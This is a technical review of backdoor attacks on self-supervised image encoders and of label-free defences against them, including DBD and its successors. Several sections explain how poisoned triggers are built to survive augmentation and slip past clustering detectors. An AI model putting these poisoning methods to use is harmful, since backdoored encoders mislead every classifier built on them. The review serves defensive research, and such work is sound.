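# Removing backdoors from pretrained encoders without labels, when all or only part of the model can be retrained

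## Backdoored encoders and what a defender can change

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the input's representation. A good encoder gives similar representations to photographs of similar things, so a developer can build an image classifier on top of it with a small labelled dataset and modest hardware. Most developers download an encoder that a large laboratory or a stranger has already trained, rather than training their own.

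That habit creates a security problem. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in the encoder, so that it handles ordinary images normally but produces a misleading representation of any image containing a secret pattern. Every classifier built on the encoder can inherit the flaw. Removing the backdoor is difficult, partly because the encoder was trained without labels while most older defences need them, and partly because people who download encoders often do so because they cannot afford to train one.

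### Pretraining first, then a head

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two stages in building a classifier from a pretrained encoder. In the first, a well-funded company pretrains the encoder on a huge collection of images, with or without captions, that nobody has sorted into classes. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training goal is made from the data itself. In the second, a user with a specific task, such as recognising traffic signs, runs a small labelled dataset through the encoder and trains a classification head on the resulting representations. The classification head is the few layers that turn a representation into a class. Researchers call the user's task, and everything that belongs to it, "downstream".

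Encoders trained on captioned images can be used to classify images without a trained head, so a defender has no head to repair. OpenAI's CLIP, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, also has a text encoder. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the system picks the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the image's.

Encoders have grown a great deal since this research began. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one with 7 billion weights and distilled it into smaller versions. Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or features of another (the teacher). According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound images, the pretraining set held 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, and two of the smaller versions have 86 million and 307 million weights.

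DINOv3's designers intended it to be used frozen, with its weights unchanged after pretraining. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used the largest version this way. It trained a head of about 2.1 million weights to classify chest X-rays and left the encoder's 7 billion weights alone. Frozen encoders also supply the visual input to language models that answer questions about pictures, which *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes as a main current use of encoders trained on images and text. Freezing saves a lot of work, but it also leaves any backdoor in the encoder unchanged.

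### Contrastive learning

Most of the attacks below exploit a form of self-supervised learning called contrastive learning. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a well-known version, SimCLR. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder $f$ turns each copy $\tilde{x}_i$ into a representation $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$, and a small extra network, the projection head $g$, maps that to a further vector $z_i = g(h_i)$. Training adjusts the weights of $f$ and $g$ so that two copies of one image end up with similar vectors and copies of different images with dissimilar ones. The quantity that training reduces is the NT-Xent loss (normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy):

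$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}\, \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two copies of one image, and $k$ runs over all $2N$ copies in the batch. Cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 0 when $k = i$ and 1 otherwise, so copy $i$ is not compared with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction measures how much copy $i$ resembles copy $j$ relative to the other copies in the batch, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the fraction approaches 1.

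A batch of two images gives four copies, two of each image. With $\tau = 0.5$, if a copy has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 and 0 with the two copies of the other image, the fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the similarity with the partner falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 1.04. Real batches are much bigger. With 8,192 images, the denominator for each matching pair includes terms for 16,382 copies of other images.

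After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep only $f$. The projection head is different from the classification head, which is added later and usually needs labels. To test what the encoder had learned, Chen and colleagues froze it and trained a single linear layer on its representations. This gave 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

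The contrastive loss uses no class labels, yet images of the same class tend to get similar representations. A defender without labels can therefore hope to cluster the representations and use the clusters in place of classes. The attacker also benefits, because the encoder can easily match two copies of an image on any feature that survives cropping and recolouring in both, and a well-chosen pattern can be such a feature. Results on contrastive encoders may not hold for other self-supervised methods, such as BYOL, which does not compare an image with other images, or masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches.

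### Triggers, target classes and two scores

A trigger is a pattern that activates a backdoor when added to an input. It may be a small coloured square or a change spread so faintly over the image that people miss it. The target class is the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to be assigned to.

Researchers score an attack, and a defence against it, with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Write $F$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true class of an image $x$, $\mathcal{T}$ for the operation that adds the trigger, and $t$ for the target class. The definitions that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, use then come to

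$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[F(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[F(\mathcal{T}(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. Without the trigger, the classifier gets 870 right, so clean accuracy is 87%. The tester sets aside the 100 images that belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 900. The classifier assigns 855 of these to the target class, so the attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%. A defence has worked if the attack success rate drops close to zero while clean accuracy stays near 87%. Both numbers are needed because a defence can also lower the attack success rate by ruining the classifier.

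Including target-class images in the count inflates the attack success rate, because a classifier with no backdoor scores about 10% on a ten-class test just by recognising them. Some published figures seem to include them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, by Li, Pang and colleagues, reports two attacks that barely worked, with success rates of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 1.2% or 1.3% on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class relative. These rates are roughly one divided by the number of classes. A remaining success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 can therefore mean that the backdoor no longer works.

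### Where the poison enters

A backdoor can reach a finished classifier through the encoder, the labelled data for the later task, or both. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate threats.

A poisoned encoder is a released encoder that already contains a backdoor. A classifier built on it inherits the backdoor even if the user's own data is clean. Poisoned downstream data is a labelled dataset for the later task into which an attacker has placed triggered samples. Freezing the encoder gives no protection in this case, even if the encoder is clean. With a clean encoder, a trainable head, and triggered images making up 20% of the target class, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 92% on CIFAR-10 at 85% clean accuracy. An attacker who supplies both the encoder and the data can put the same trigger in both, and cleaning only one can leave the trigger working through the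 other.

Two attackers working independently might also poison the encoder and the downstream data with different triggers and target classes. The user cannot tell in advance which of these cases applies, or whether there has been an attack at all. Much of the work on encoders assumes a poisoned encoder and clean downstream data, so a defence that succeeds under that assumption remains untested against poisoned downstream data.

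### How an encoder comes to be poisoned

Some attackers who backdoor encoders control the training itself, either as a dishonest provider or as a third party who alters a clean encoder and uploads it. Others can only add poisoned images to the pretraining set. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) calls these "training-control" and "training-agnostic" attacks, respectively.

BadEncoder is a training-control attack. It alters a clean encoder so that triggered images get nearly the same representation as a few sample images of the target class, while the representations of clean images barely change. Jia and colleagues reached a 99% attack success rate on a traffic-sign task, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 1% in most of their experiments. The attack also worked on CLIP's image encoder, so this threat is not limited to toy models.

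BadEncoder gives triggered images representations that form a tight cluster away from those of clean images, and defenders can look for that cluster. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues, presents DRUPE, an attack that avoids forming such a cluster. DRUPE moves the representations of triggered images in among those of clean images and spreads them over a wider region. Like BadEncoder, it requires control of training.

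An attacker who can't access training can post poisoned images on the web for data-collection scripts to pick up. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that checking a billion scraped images by hand would cost about as much as labelling them, so nobody does it. In their attack, SSL-Backdoor, the trigger appears only on images of the target class, so the encoder learns to associate it with that class. With about 650 training images (0.5%) poisoned, a classifier using one BYOL encoder mistook 966 triggered test images for Rottweilers, compared with 32 when it used a clean encoder. Two older training methods, which don't train the encoder to represent altered copies of an image similarly, were much less affected, but their encoders were also far less accurate.

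Li and colleagues' CTRL attack uses a nearly invisible trigger and entangles the representations of triggered images with those of the target class. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, which leads the encoder to give similar representations to triggered images and to objects of the target class. Clustering defences depend on poisoned samples forming a separate cluster, and it is harder to tell whether they do under these data-only attacks than under BadEncoder.

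The data-only attacks also vary widely in strength. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the CorruptEncoder paper reports attack success rates of 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor, 28.8% for CTRL and 96.2% for CorruptEncoder. CorruptEncoder's designers had an interest in the outcome, but the CTRL paper reports similar figures for CTRL on such a subset, between 20% and 39%. Its headline rate of 99% is for CIFAR-10, and its main comparison on that dataset shows only 62% to 85%. Lowering SSL-Backdoor's success rate from 5% to 1% is a weak test of a defence.

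Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* that a data-only attacker does not need class labels. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that its attack succeeds more often than earlier data-only attacks and that existing detectors perform poorly against it. *DSBA* (2026) presents an attack designed for stealth.

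It is unclear how far the data-only results carry over to today's encoders. Saha's group and *CorruptEncoder* both mainly used ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million weights, and hundred-class subsets of ImageNet, and both cite limited computing power. Poisoning 0.5% of DINOv3's pretraining set would take more than 8 million images. However, the required share may be much smaller for encoders trained on captioned images. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 0.001% was enough. At DINOv3's scale, that would be about 17,000 images, which a determined attacker could easily supply.

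### What the defender has to work with

Unlabelled images are the easiest resource for a defender to get. *SSL-Cleanse* assumes that the defender has the suspect encoder and a small set of unlabelled images, which need not come from the pretraining data, but doesn't know the classes or the downstream task. Labels are scarcer. A downstream user has some, but only for one task, and the labelled images may be poisoned.

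Requiring images known to be clean is much more demanding than requiring unlabelled images, because somebody has to vouch that they are clean. Saha and colleagues assume the defender has a small set of clean unlabelled images and use it to distil the suspect encoder into a student, hoping that a student that never sees the trigger will not learn to respond to it. The defender in *Secure Transfer Learning* has no such set. *DEFUSE* likewise states that defenders can rarely get clean images of the kind the encoder was trained on.

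The pretraining data is harder still to obtain, since companies usually keep it private. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) searches the whole poisoned training set for suspicious images. The organisation making the encoder can do this, but somebody who has only downloaded it cannot. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who sees none of the training data and changes no weights in the suspect encoder. This defender compares the encoder's representations with those from public encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which helps only if the public encoders are clean.

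Memory also limits what a defender can change. Ordinary training updates a weight using its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Zhang and colleagues argue that users with small devices often lack the memory to compute gradients for a whole pretrained encoder. The options differ most in how much of the model a defender can update, so the terms for this need to be defined.

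| Degree of retraining | Starting point | Weights that may change | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Random weights | All, in a new encoder | A large pretraining set and the budget to use it |
| Full-parameter update | The suspect encoder | All | Memory for the gradients of the whole network |
| Partial retraining | The suspect encoder | A chosen part, such as the last few layers | Less memory, and a sound way to choose the part |
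| Head-only training | The suspect encoder, frozen | Only those of the classification head | Labels for the task and little memory |
| No update | The finished model | None | A way to check or correct each input as it arrives |

Head-only training is the extreme case of partial retraining. Unlearning and distillation can each fall under more than one category in the table. Unlearning is further training that makes a model stop responding to a trigger, and a defender can apply it to every weight or to a few. Distillation trains a student encoder to copy the suspect one. The student can start from random weights, as in retraining from scratch, but it needs far less data because it learns from the suspect encoder instead of the original data, and it may copy some of the backdoor too. Of these options, only retraining from scratch discards everything the attacker did to the weights, and even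 that fails if the poisoned images are still in the training set.

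## Where poisoned samples sit when an encoder is trained without labels

Clustering defences rely on poisoned samples lying apart from clean ones in representation space. This assumption, known as latent separability, comes from work on classifiers trained with labels, where it holds for many attacks. When an encoder is trained without labels, poisoned images may instead lie near clean images of their true class, which makes them fairly harmless, or among images of the target class, which makes them harmful and hard to spot.

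### Why labels push poisoned images together

In the standard attack on a labelled dataset, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some images of dogs, trucks and ships and labels them all "cat". The case for clustering then runs as follows:

1. Supervised training ties the trigger to the target label, because the patch is the only thing that the mislabelled images have in common.
2. The network therefore represents these images mainly by their patch, so they gather in a cluster of their own, apart from the real cats.
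3. A clustering algorithm run on everything labelled "cat" will find that cluster, and the defender can delete it and train again.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, offer two explanations for the second step. One is that the network has to learn a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in a picture of a truck, and this signal pulls the poisoned images away from the clean ones. The other is that fitting the poisoned images is almost a separate task from recognising cats, and nothing in training rewards the network for representing poisoned and clean images alike.

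Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, attribute the clustering of poisoned images more directly to the labels. They trained networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and plotted the representations. After ordinary supervised training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster, both in an attack that changes labels and in one that leaves them correct. Supervised training adjusts both the encoder and the classification head to reduce label errors, so the encoder can keep moving triggered images closer together until the head can separate them easily.

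### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early defence that uses this idea and needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the untrusted dataset, runs every training image through it and records the output of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups these vectors by label and compresses them with independent component analysis, because distances become less informative when vectors have many dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits each label's vectors into two clusters.

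K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspect. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split into two clusters of similar size. In a poisoned class, more than 99% of the poisoned samples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones, so a cluster holding 10% of a class is suspicious if the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned that much.
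- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number that receive their given label and $p$ the number that receive the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below a threshold, by default 1, the cluster counts as poisoned. Suppose a cluster of 500 "speed limit" signs gets 20 votes for speed limit and 430 for stop sign. The ratio is 0.05, and the cluster probably consists of stop signs with a sticker on them.
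- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all samples. It approaches 1 for two tight, distant clusters and 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The method worked well on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. However, it uses labels both to train the network and to sort the vectors, so it cannot be applied directly to an encoder trained on unlabelled images.

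The amount of poison also matters. Huang and colleagues tried activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image. It removed all 2,500 poisoned images and about 9,700 clean ones, and clean accuracy after retraining was only 77%. Qi and colleagues poisoned just 150 images, or 0.3%, with the same kind of attack, and activation clustering removed none of them. SPECTRE, a later clustering defence that uses more robust statistics, found 96% of the same poisoned images, so they were still separated from the clean ones. The second step of the argument therefore held in this case, but the third failed.

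### Attacks built to remove the separation

Some attackers target the second step. If they control training, they can add a loss term that mixes poisoned and clean representations, as DRUPE does for encoders. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only add training images could do the same, and designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

Adap-Blend leaves the correct label on half of its triggered images, and Adap-Patch on two thirds. The trigger alone therefore no longer predicts the target label, so the network has to combine it with other features of the image. The triggered training images also carry weakened and varied versions of the trigger, which scatters them in representation space. At test time the attacker uses the trigger at full strength, which restores much of the attack success lost by leaving correct labels on those images.

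On CIFAR-10, with 150 images carrying the false label, the silhouette score between poisoned and clean images was 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for six ordinary attacks. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every ordinary attack, but only 7% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. After the defender retrained on the filtered data, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69% of the time and Adap-Patch 95%.

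These attacks became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150. Even with 150, a linear boundary could partly separate poisoned images from clean ones if it was fitted by someone who already knew which were poisoned. So the defences can fail even when the two groups are still partly separable.

### What changes when the labels go

Huang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with SimCLR, which trains without labels. This time the poisoned images did not form their own cluster. A truck with a patch on it lay near other trucks, whatever label the attacker had given it.

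One reason they give is that, without labels, nothing links the patch to the target class. They also argue that SimCLR's heavy alterations to each image damage the trigger too much for the encoder to learn it.

Activation clustering would not detect the poisoned samples here, because they don't form a separate cluster. But the attacker's false labels are now easy to notice, since an image that lies among the trucks and is labelled "cat" looks like a labelling mistake. Researchers already had methods for training on mislabelled data. Huang and colleagues built their defence, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD), on this observation.

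DBD is for a defender who trains a whole classifier on a labelled dataset from an untrusted source. It needs no clean images. It trains a new encoder from random weights, so it does not repair a poisoned one that somebody else has released.

### The three stages of DBD

**Stage one: train the encoder without labels.** The defender discards all the labels and trains an encoder $f_\theta$ with SimCLR's loss on every image in the dataset $D$, poisoned ones included:

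$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NT-Xent}}(x;\theta)$$

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder for 100 passes through the data instead of the 1,000 in their first experiment, because the later stages do not need a fully trained encoder.

**Stage two: train a head and look for bad labels.** The defender freezes the encoder, brings back the labels and trains a classification head on all the images for ten passes. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a reversed term to the usual one. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the head gives to class $k$, and let $q_k$ be 1 for the labelled class $y$ and 0 for every other class. The two terms are

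$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\log p_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = C\,(1-p_y).$$

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the reversed term replaces it with a large negative constant, $-C$. DBD weights the usual term by 0.1 and the reversed term by 1.

The reversed term changes which images have the most influence on the head. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient that raises the score of an image's own label has size $1-p_y$, so the images that fit their labels worst have the most influence, and the head slowly learns the attacker's labels. The reversed term's gradient has size $C\,p_y(1-p_y)$, which shrinks toward 0 as $p_y$ does. With $C = 9.2$, an image whose label gets a probability of 2% has about twice the gradient of one at 50% under cross-entropy, but only about an eighth of it under DBD's weighted loss. A triggered truck labelled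 "cat" therefore has little effect on the head and keeps a high loss.

The defender then ranks the images by loss and keeps the labels of the lowest 50%, which is 25,000 images in CIFAR-10. With the BadNets attack, which pastes a small patch onto images and changes their labels, only 8 of these 25,000 images were poisoned. There were 6 with Blended and 38 with WaNet, which bends the image slightly. The filter also discards the labels of many clean images, which is acceptable because the next stage can still use the images.

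**Stage three: update every weight.** The defender now treats the low-loss half as labelled data and the rest as unlabelled, and trains the encoder and head together with MixMatch, a method for learning from a mixture of the two. MixMatch guesses a label $\bar{q}$ for each unlabelled image from the model's own predictions, blends pairs of images and their labels, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,q)\in X'} H(p_x, q) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K\,|U'|}\sum_{(u,\bar q)\in U'} \lVert p_u - \bar q \rVert_2^2 .$$

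$X'$ and $U'$ are the blended labelled and unlabelled batches, $H$ is cross-entropy, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the guessed labels (15 for CIFAR-10). The defender ranks the images again after every pass, so an image can regain or lose its label. If a triggered truck image has lost its false label, its guessed label will probably be "truck", in which case training on it counteracts the backdoor.

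DBD trains an encoder from scratch, followed by head-only training and then a full-parameter update. It takes many times longer than ordinary supervised training.

### Which stage does the work

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They poisoned 5% of the images in most attacks and 2.5% in the label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on images of the target class and keeps their labels. They also tried versions of DBD with parts removed or replaced. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

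| Version | BadNets | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.82 / 99.19 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.29 / 98.64 |
| DBD, but with an encoder trained on labels | 93.66 / 100 | 90.70 / 98.50 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 81.91 / 98.40 |
| Frozen label-free encoder, head trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 82.08 / 5.87 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 80.29 / 9.48 |
| Frozen label-free encoder, head trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.81 / 5.43 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.15 / 7.08 |
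| The same, with the head then tuned on the low-loss half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 77.44 / 1.44 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 78.51 / 5.87 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.45 / 0.34 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.20 / 0.39 |

Against BadNets, full DBD cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.96% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the protection comes from training the encoder without labels. When the encoder was trained with labels, the attack still succeeded every time, even with the filter and MixMatch.

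With the encoder left frozen after stage one, clean accuracy against BadNets is 82% and attack success is 5%. Updating all the parameters adds ten points of accuracy and removes most of the remaining attack success. Some of that 5% was probably ordinary misclassification rather than the backdoor. A classifier that gets 18% of images wrong, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine other classes, would assign about 2% of all images to the target class by mistake.

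A defender who can't update a whole encoder can't count on a frozen one being safe, although DBD's frozen encoder is already fairly safe. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned the downstream data, their attack succeeded 92% of the time with a clean, frozen encoder. They used a three-layer head and an encoder trained on a different set of images, whereas DBD's encoder had trained on the poisoned images themselves and had learned to place them near their true classes. Either difference might explain the gap.

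DBD also worked on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where attack success stayed below 0.5%, and on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the images poisoned. Replacing SimCLR with BYOL or MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, made little difference. With BYOL, the BadNets attack succeeded 0.82% of the time, and clean accuracy was 92%. BYOL does not compare each image with other images, so the result does not depend on that comparison.

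### An attacker who knows about DBD

If DBD works by scattering poisoned images among their true classes, an attacker who knows this will look for a trigger that keeps them together. Huang and colleagues built such an attack. The attacker trains an encoder $g$ on clean CIFAR-10 images and then searches for the trigger $t$ that solves

$$\min_{t}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(g(G(x;t)),\,\bar g'\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(\bar g',\,\bar g_i\big).$$

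Here $G(x;t)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, $M$ is the number of images to be poisoned, $\bar g'$ is the centre of their representations, $\bar g_i$ is the centre of class $i$, and $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the triggered images together, and the second pushes them away from every class.

The attacker had the entire clean dataset and could alter every pixel without hiding the changes. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time with DBD, at 93.2% clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues think the attack failed because the attacker had tuned the trigger to one encoder, while DBD trained another from different random weights.

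This is only modest evidence of robustness. The objective does not include SimCLR's cropping and recolouring, so it does not favour triggers that survive them. The attacker also tuned against a single encoder, and tuning against several might have produced a trigger that transfers. Finally, the objective tries to gather the poisoned images in their own cluster, but an attacker only needs triggered images to land inside the target class.

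### Triggers that survive training without labels

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL both succeed, to different degrees, against encoders that train without labels. Huang and colleagues left attacks on self-supervised learning out of their tests because, they said, such attackers need control over more than the data. This is true of BadEncoder, but SSL-Backdoor needs control over only the data.

BadNets stamps its trigger on images from many classes and relies on false labels to link them, so once DBD discards the labels, the trigger no longer predicts anything about the rest of the image. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL instead put the trigger only on images of the target class, so it remains linked to what those images show even without labels. DBD's first reason for safety therefore does not apply to these attacks, which leaves only the claim that augmentation (cropping, recolouring and other alterations) destroys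 the trigger.

Li and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch. When the patch was always in the lower right corner, the attack did no better than chance, presumably because many random crops cut the patch off. When they placed it at random positions, the attack succeeded between 33% and 53% of the time, depending on the training method. The patches in Huang and colleagues' BadNets and label-consistent tests were even smaller, at 2×2 pixels. Their small size may be why DBD stopped the label-consistent attack, which, like SSL-Backdoor, puts its trigger only on the target class. Huang and colleagues also suggest that DBD stopped it because the attack distorts its images so that a network classifies them as various other classes.

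CTRL's trigger is much harder to destroy because any crop of the image contains some of it. The trigger strengthens chosen frequencies in the colour channels, which produces a faint pattern repeated across the whole image. With only 1% of the images poisoned, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 62% with BYOL to 85% with SimCLR.

Li and colleagues trace this to representation invariance, the similarity between altered copies of one image that contrastive training produces. Let $x$ be an image of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger added, and suppose that the encoder mixes the two linearly:

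$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Mark the second altered copy with a plus sign. Training tries to make the two copies of $x_*$ similar, and their similarity expands to

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big].$$

The first term rewards matching representations of the clean image, the second rewards matching representations of the trigger, and the last rewards similarity between the trigger and the target-class image. Training can raise the total without labels by moving the trigger's representation towards that of the target class. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of something else, that picture's representation also moves towards the target class.

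The explanation also predicts that a trigger can be too strong. Under some assumptions about how a well-trained encoder spreads its representations, Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between triggered images of other classes and clean images of the target class is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, rises to 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and falls below zero at $\alpha = 0.95$. A weak trigger barely moves an image, and a very strong one swamps everything else, so that triggered images drift away from the target class.

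Li and colleagues checked this by counting how many of the 100 nearest neighbours of triggered images in representation space belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, the share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same curve with some delay. In a supervised attack, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. The linear mixing is only an approximation, but the rise and fall are good evidence that CTRL works by placing triggered images inside the target class.

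Detectors that rely on separation do poorly as a result. Li and colleagues ran activation clustering on a CTRL-poisoned encoder, supplying the labels the method needs. The target class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes, so the method missed it. They also tested SCAn, which checks for a statistical mixture of two groups within a class. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, SCAn detected 97% of triggered images in a supervised attack with a patch, 63% in a supervised attack with CTRL's frequency trigger, and 28% when the encoder had trained on CTRL's trigger without labels. The comparison suggests that the frequency trigger and training without labels each make detection harder.

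None of these experiments tests DBD against CTRL, but there is little reason to expect it to work. Stage one would train the backdoor into the encoder. In stage two, the poisoned images would carry correct labels and lie near their own class, so most would have a low loss and stay in the trusted half. Updating all the parameters might weaken the backdoor, but probably not by much. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole CTRL-poisoned model on labelled images, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 86% when they trained only the head.

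### Later tests of DBD and its successors

DBD's results have also proved hard to reproduce with ordinary supervised attacks. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ran DBD on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. On ResNet-18, BadNets and WaNet each succeeded about 15% of the time, while four other attacks, including Blended, succeeded 83% to 100% of the time.

The stage-two filter seems to have failed. With Blended, 11.6% of the images in the trusted, low-loss half were poisoned, slightly worse than picking at random. With BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figure was 19.9%. The maximum possible at a 10% poisoning rate is 20%, so the filter had kept nearly every poisoned image. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning the clean task. When the head cannot fit the clean images well, the losses on those images rise into the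 same range as the losses on poisoned ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested DBD again in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, this time with 5% of the images poisoned and several repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates averaged 2% for BadNets and 7% for Blended, much closer to the original results. The amount of poison may account for some of the difference, although Huang and colleagues reported that DBD worked with 20% of the images poisoned. DBD still failed against an attack whose trigger varies from image to image (99.8% attack success) and against a low-frequency trigger (96.7%). On Tiny-ImageNet, it failed against all seven attacks tested.

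One result in the 2026 paper favours DBD. Adap-Blend, an attack designed to defeat clustering, succeeded only 6% of the time against DBD, but at least 60% of the time against each of the four other existing defences in the comparison. Adap-Blend prevents poisoned images from forming their own cluster under supervised training, and DBD does not rely on such a cluster.

Zhao and Wressnegger's own defences, like DBD, divide the dataset and train on the trustworthy part, but they drop the label-free encoder. HARVEY, from the 2025 paper, looks for the poisoned images instead of the clean ones, since networks usually learn a backdoor faster than the intended task. Over several rounds, it trains a deliberately backdoored network on the images with the lowest loss and raises that network's loss on the rest. It uses only the reversed half of DBD's loss, $C(1-p_y)$, and splits the data at $C/2$. An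 image therefore counts as poisoned if the backdoored network gives its label a probability above one half, so the defender no longer has to choose what share of images to keep. A second check returns clean images of the target class to the trusted set, and the defender trains a new classifier on that set.

HARVEY kept attack success below 2% in its first CIFAR-10 tests, with clean accuracy close to that of an undefended network. In the 2026 tests, Adap-Blend beat it 75% of the time. A likely reason is that HARVEY relies on the network learning the backdoor quickly, and Adap-Blend's correctly labelled triggered images slow that learning.

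The 2026 defence, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), almost reverses DBD's rule, which treats the images that its model fits best as clean. ABCS selects the images for which an ordinary supervised network's predictions stay uncertain longest. After each pass through the data, it computes the entropy of the network's prediction for every image, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It rescales these values to between 0 and 1, averages them over 40 passes and keeps the images with the highest averages. Poisoned images score low because the network's predictions for them become confident early and stay that way. During selection, ABCS also trains the network to be less confident about images whose predictions are already uncertain, which widens the gap between their scores and those of the poisoned images.

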